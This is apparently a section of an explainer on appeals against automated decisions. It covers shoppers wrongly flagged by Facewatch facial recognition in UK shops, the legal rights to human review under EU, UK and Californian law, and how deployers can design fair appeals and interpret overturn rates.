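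### What the ejected shoppers met afterwards

In May 2026 the Guardian interviewed three people whom British shops using Facewatch had wrongly treated as thieves. The Romanian outlets Digi24 (in *Vinovați până la proba contrarie*) and Știrile ProTV retold the interviews in detail.

Ian Clayton, the pensioner whom Home Bargains ejected in Chester, rang the number on the Facewatch poster. A recorded message told him that the company took no calls and that he should send an email. He learned what he was accused of only after formally requesting his personal data. Home Bargains eventually apologised and, without admitting liability, offered him a £100 voucher if he kept the incident confidential, but he refused the offer.

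A guard at a B&M shop told Jennie Sanders that the system had flagged her and that he would have to accompany her round the shop. To find out why, she had to send Facewatch a copy of her passport. The entry accused her of stealing a bottle of wine, which she says never happened. B&M replied that it no longer had any information about the incident, including that day's CCTV. Her entry was removed from the system and she got a £25 voucher. She also complained to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, and Știrile ProTV reports that she had heard nothing seven months later.

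Sainsbury's staff confused Warren Rajah with another man, and it took him a long exchange of emails to establish that he wasn't on the watchlist. He received an apology and a £75 voucher, and said nobody had explained how to appeal.

Byron Long was able to clear his name because the CCTV footage still existed and he obtained it. B&M then apologised, confirmed that his data was no longer on Facewatch and offered him £25, which he rejected as an insult, according to Shipton (2026) in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case*. Sanders also got her entry removed, but without a recording she will never be able to show that she didn't take the wine.

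Facewatch said it had acted promptly in each of the Guardian's cases. That may be true of the time after each complaint reached someone who could deal with it, but it leaves out what people had to do to get it there. B&M told Long that challenging suspected shoplifters is extremely difficult and that "sadly we don't always get it right". Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner and now a non-executive director of Facewatch, objects to calling such people victims of facial recognition. In *Is tech blaming making facial recognition a victim of its own success?*, he accepts that they deserve answers, but argues that errors are very rare and invariably human, and compares the software to a roadside breath test. The comparison is a good argument for an appeal, because a British driver who fails at the roadside gets a second, more reliable test at the police station and can contest the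 result in court.

Three interviews can't show how most complaints go, though other shoppers describe the same obstacles. *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (Big Brother Watch, 2026) covers a woman wrongly accused of stealing shoes, and quotes the group's Jasleen Chaggar complaining that people are "forced to hand over even more personal data just to be told the accusation". In October a journalist visited the Sainsbury's store that had ejected Matt Arnold, where live alerts had resumed. According to TechRadar's *Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper*, the full privacy information was available only through a QR code leading to Facewatch's policy, and Sainsbury's referred data privacy questions to Facewatch.

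Going to the regulator is a slow alternative. The ICO told Facewatch in 2023 that it had broken several data protection rules, imposed no penalty after the company gave assurances, and warned that it might take enforcement action if it learned of more incidents. Shipton reports that by February 2026 the ICO was asking B&M and Facewatch about Long. An investigation like this may improve the system for everyone, but it doesn't get one person off a watchlist quickly.

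### Who has a legal right to human review?

In Britain and the EU, the most useful right for an ejected shopper is the right to ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. This right has little to do with AI, and people have it whether or not they are customers. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support* page advises people to email the companies involved, which must reply within a month, and then to complain to the ICO. This helps someone like Clayton, whose entry was wrong, much more than someone like Rajah, who had no watchlist entry to correct.

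Several laws add rights that concern automated decisions in particular:

| Law | Who may use it | What counts as human involvement | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Anyone facing a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | A person who does more than follow the score | People whose case a member of staff really considered |
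| UK data protection law, as reformed in 2025 | Broadly the same people | "Meaningful human involvement" | The same people as under Article 22 |
| California's rules on automated decisions, from 1 January 2027 | State residents, for decisions on finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | A person who understands the output, weighs other information and can change the result | Ejected shoppers; many bank customers, whose data falls under a federal law |
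| EU Digital Services Act | Users whose posts or accounts an online platform restricts, and people who report content | Qualified staff supervise the decision on a complaint | Customers of shops and banks; users of small platforms |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People seriously affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk AI in Annex III | Makes no difference, since the right applies even when a person decides | People whom an ordinary chatbot refuses or fraud software blocks |

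Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision about an individual, automated processing alone produces it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, since SCHUFA only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that, as a result, the rule now covers companies that supply scores and is a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, generally with a right to human review.

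A supermarket that uses facial recognition will say that its guard decides whom to eject. In *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, the ICO says that the stricter conditions on automated decisions don't cover systems that only support a human decision, though the human input must be active and have a meaningful influence on the outcome. A shop can therefore take an ejection outside these conditions by adding a reviewer, and the shopper then loses the right to a further human review, which the first was supposed to make unnecessary. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the camera's alert might itself count as the decision if the guard ejects nearly everyone it flags, because the guard is then drawing strongly on it. But that ruling was about credit, and a court might not extend it to ejections from shops.

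Article 22 could still change. According to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a wider package whose data protection half was much more contested in May than its AI half. EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a later draft from the member states dropped the plan to weaken Article 22.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, lets organisations automate more decisions as long as they tell the person, hear their side and offer human review. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, including faces processed to identify people. The ICO put its older *Live Facial Recognition Technology* guidance under review because of the Act. Organisations must also now provide a way to complain about how they use personal data, and acknowledge each complaint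 within 30 days.

California's rules let people opt out of some automated decisions, but a business can generally refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that went further, requiring a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed that law before it took effect and then began rewriting it, so a deployer should work from the current statute rather than guides to the 2024 text.

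The Digital Services Act gives the most complete right of appeal, but only to people dealing with online platforms. A platform that suspends an account has to give a reason and disclose whether it used automation. The user has at least six months to complain free of charge, and can afterwards take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform.

Article 86 of the AI Act suits the ejected shopper better than Article 22 because, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, a guard's involvement doesn't remove the right. But it entitles him only to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The shop can give that explanation and still refuse to let him back in.

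The starting date of the Article 86 right is also open to argument. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III of the Act to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was not delayed. On that reading, the right has existed since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among the postponed sections, so a shop could reply that it doesn't have a high-risk system yet, although deployers can avoid that dispute by answering requests now.

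None of these laws does much to help a person waiting for a transfer that the sender's bank has blocked. The bank made its decision about the sender, and the recipient may not even learn about the block.

### Designing an appeal

A deployer can offer more than the law requires, and an ordinary supermarket can do so at little cost. When the guard first speaks to the shopper, he should hand over a card with a reference number, the time, the shop's name and the ways to appeal, so that a person without an account has something to quote. The card or the first reply should also give a reason specific enough to dispute. An innocent shopper told that "our records link you to the theft of a bottle of wine here on 3 May" can check where she was that day, which she cannot do if told only that "you were flagged by our system".

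Appeal channels should include a staffed phone line, a web form and a postal address, because some people don't use email. Whoever receives the appeal first should stay responsible for it until it ends, so that a shopper, for example, doesn't have to coordinate between the shop and its software vendor.

**Checking identity.** The deployer needs some check on who is appealing, because otherwise a violent former partner could send in a woman's photograph and learn which shop she uses. But a passport mainly proves a name, and a watchlist entry may not contain one. Foodstuffs, for example, records a name only if the person volunteers it or staff obtain it some other way. A fresh photograph, or a visit to the service desk, lets the reviewer compare the person's face with the entry. The deployer should delete the photograph when the appeal ends and keep it out of every other system.

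When someone opens an appeal, the company should preserve the relevant footage the same day. Sainsbury's system holds pictures of detected faces for up to seven days, while a company has a month to answer a request for data, so the picture may be gone if staff wait until they draft the reply. The deployer can avoid Sanders's situation altogether by never keeping a watchlist entry after the evidence for it has been deleted. Before deleting the video, staff must either attach the relevant clip to the entry or delete the entry too.

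The reviewer should not have made the entry, confirmed the match or approached the shopper, and should not report to anyone who did. A small shop may have to ask another branch for a reviewer. The reviewer begins with the original incident, since the entry itself may be false.

The invented supermarket could meet a short deadline for deciding appeals. Suppose that all of the roughly 109 people whom its staff wrongly approach each year appeal, along with a fifth of the 468 people whom the cameras flag correctly. That makes about 203 appeals a year, which would take roughly three hours a week at 45 minutes each. The shop could promise a decision within five working days and grant any appeal it hasn't decided by then, unless a named manager extends the deadline and explains why.

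Five days is still a long time for someone who can't buy food. While the appeal is open, the shop can tell guards to watch the person without approaching, or deliver groceries if the alleged incident was violent. A platform can let a banned seller receive payments and answer customers without listing new goods. Interim relief should be easiest to get when the decision rests on a single piece of evidence and the person has no alternative nearby.

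Danielle Horan was twice accused and removed from stores after a false Facewatch entry reached other shops in her area, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). If the first shop had deleted only its own entry, the others would have kept getting alerts. The deployer needs a log of everyone who received an entry, so that it can send them the correction and get confirmation.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, lacked such a process when it launched Helios in October 2024. Helios lets border officers search watchlists that separate agencies maintain. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time, but in Helios only the agency that owned a record could correct it, and officers had no proper way to report mistakes. In the first ten days they sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records, according to the ICO's *Home Office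 reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. Managers had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record concerned. A working form arrived more than a year after the launch. It identifies cases by reference number, as Biometric Update reports in *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*.

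A deployer can test its appeals process before launch by adding a volunteer to the watchlist, sharing the entry with every branch, and appealing on the volunteer's behalf. If any branch's camera still raises an alert a day after the deletion, the correction has failed.

Someone who wins an appeal should get a written statement that the accusation was false, a list of everywhere it has been deleted, and an apology from whoever made the mistake. Compensation should cover actual losses, such as the days Sanders took off work, plus something for distress. Vouchers are a poor choice because they can be spent only at the shop that threw the person out. The company should never require the person to stay silent, which would also keep other shoppers from learning that such mistakes happen.

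### The Foodstuffs removal process

Foodstuffs North Island publishes enough about its New Zealand supermarkets to check them against this list. Someone on a store's watchlist can request removal by emailing the store's name, the date and time of the incident, a description of what happened and the reason for removal. Store staff then have discretion to remove the person "in limited circumstances".

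| Part of an appeal | What Foodstuffs describes | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with a reason | Signs for everyone; no notice to people when staff list them | Weak |
| Channel open to non-customers | An email address, with no account needed | Partly met |
| Light identity check | Staff verify identity before giving access to data, by a method it doesn't specify | Unclear |
| Fresh reviewer | Authorised staff at the store; nothing excludes whoever made the entry | Weak |
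| Deadline | None for removal requests | Missing |
| Interim relief | None | Missing |
| Correction everywhere | Stores don't share watchlists | Strong |
| Remedy | A process for misidentified people, including one led by Māori custom; no mention of compensation | Partly met |

The details Foodstuffs requires in the email are a bigger problem than the email-only channel. A guilty person can easily give the date and time of the incident, but someone staff listed by mistake may never have heard of it and would then have to request access to their data first. Foodstuffs could fix this by asking only for the store and a recent photograph.

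Staff discretion also fits badly with what the country's regulator expects. In its examples of how to correct face data, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner says a store that enrolled the wrong person would need to remove that person's information completely. Discretion makes sense when an offender asks for forgiveness after a year, but the removal of an innocent person's data shouldn't depend on it.

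Shoppers mistaken for someone on the watchlist need a different correction, because the entry belongs to the other person. The regulator suggests replacing a poor photograph or adding a note about past false matches that reviewers will see at the next alert. To do either, the store has to know which alert was wrong. Foodstuffs deletes the image behind an alert at midnight, so the best evidence may be gone when a shopper complains the next morning. Staff can still trace the watchlist entry through the stored alert records if the shopper knows roughly when the alert happened.

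Unlike most deployers, Foodstuffs requires each store to record why it granted or refused a removal, audits those records, and has watchlist entries checked every quarter. The quarterly check may well help more people than the email address does, because most people on a watchlist will never write in.

### Do explanations help offenders?

Security teams reasonably object that giving a detailed reason for a block teaches criminals how to avoid the next one. If a bank tells a customer that it holds every first payment above £900 to a new recipient, fraudsters will ask their victims for £890. An organised group could also open accounts and appeal each block to work out the rules.

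Innocent people need to know what the organisation believes about them, but they rarely need to know how its cameras detect theft. A shop can disclose the alleged incident, its date and the evidence without revealing the camera's threshold or the hour when glare makes it unreliable. A real thief learns little from the allegation because he already knows what he took. Telling him that he is on the shop's list may also keep him away, though he might try another branch.

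For payments, it is harder for a bank to explain its suspicion without revealing its detection rule, since the two can be nearly the same. The bank can say that it suspects the recipient's account and ask for an invoice, which gives an honest customer a way to respond. Sometimes it can say almost nothing. In Britain, bank staff can commit an offence by revealing that they have reported a customer for suspected money laundering. In such cases, an independent reviewer should see the whole file on the customer's behalf, and the bank should give reasons as soon as secrecy is no longer necessary.

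The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A company that considers its method secret must give the information to the authority or court handling the dispute, which decides how much the individual may see. This protects the method, but the affected person has to trust someone else to find the mistake, and that person may miss the detail that exposes it because they don't know, as the shopper does, that she was in hospital on 3 May.

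### What overturn rates measure

An overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. It doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that settle disputes under the Digital Services Act, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 rulings. The overturned decisions included cases that users won because the platform never supplied the material for review.

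An invented platform shows how far the rate can be from the truth. It bans 100,000 accounts, 3,000 of them by mistake. Of the wrongly banned users, 30% appeal, compared with 2% of the others:

| | Banned by mistake | Banned correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 900 | 1,940 | 2,840 |
| Accounts restored | 720 | 97 | 817 |

The overturn rate is 817 out of 2,840, or 29%, nearly ten times the true error rate of 3%. A platform that wants to look better can divide 817 by all 100,000 bans and report 0.8%, less than a third of the true rate. Meanwhile, 2,280 innocent users remain banned, most of them because they never appealed.

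A rising overturn rate is equally ambiguous. More of the bans may be mistaken, the reviewers may have become more lenient, or a new form may have discouraged weak appeals.

The Helios case shows how many errors can go unchallenged by the people they affect. Border officers filed more than 6,500 reports of wrong information, and the Home Office removed around 5,000 records. But none of the people wrongly stopped had complained, possibly because nobody had told them why officers stopped them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border*. An overturn rate based on travellers' complaints would have missed these errors.

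The deployer has to review a random sample of unappealed decisions to find the errors that nobody contests. At the invented platform, a careful review of 1,000 unappealed bans would find about 22 mistakes, which implies around 2,100 among all the users who did not appeal. The reviewers should restore those 22 accounts immediately. If the mistakes have a common cause, such as one bad rule, the owner should also search for everyone else it affected and reverse those bans without waiting for an appeal.
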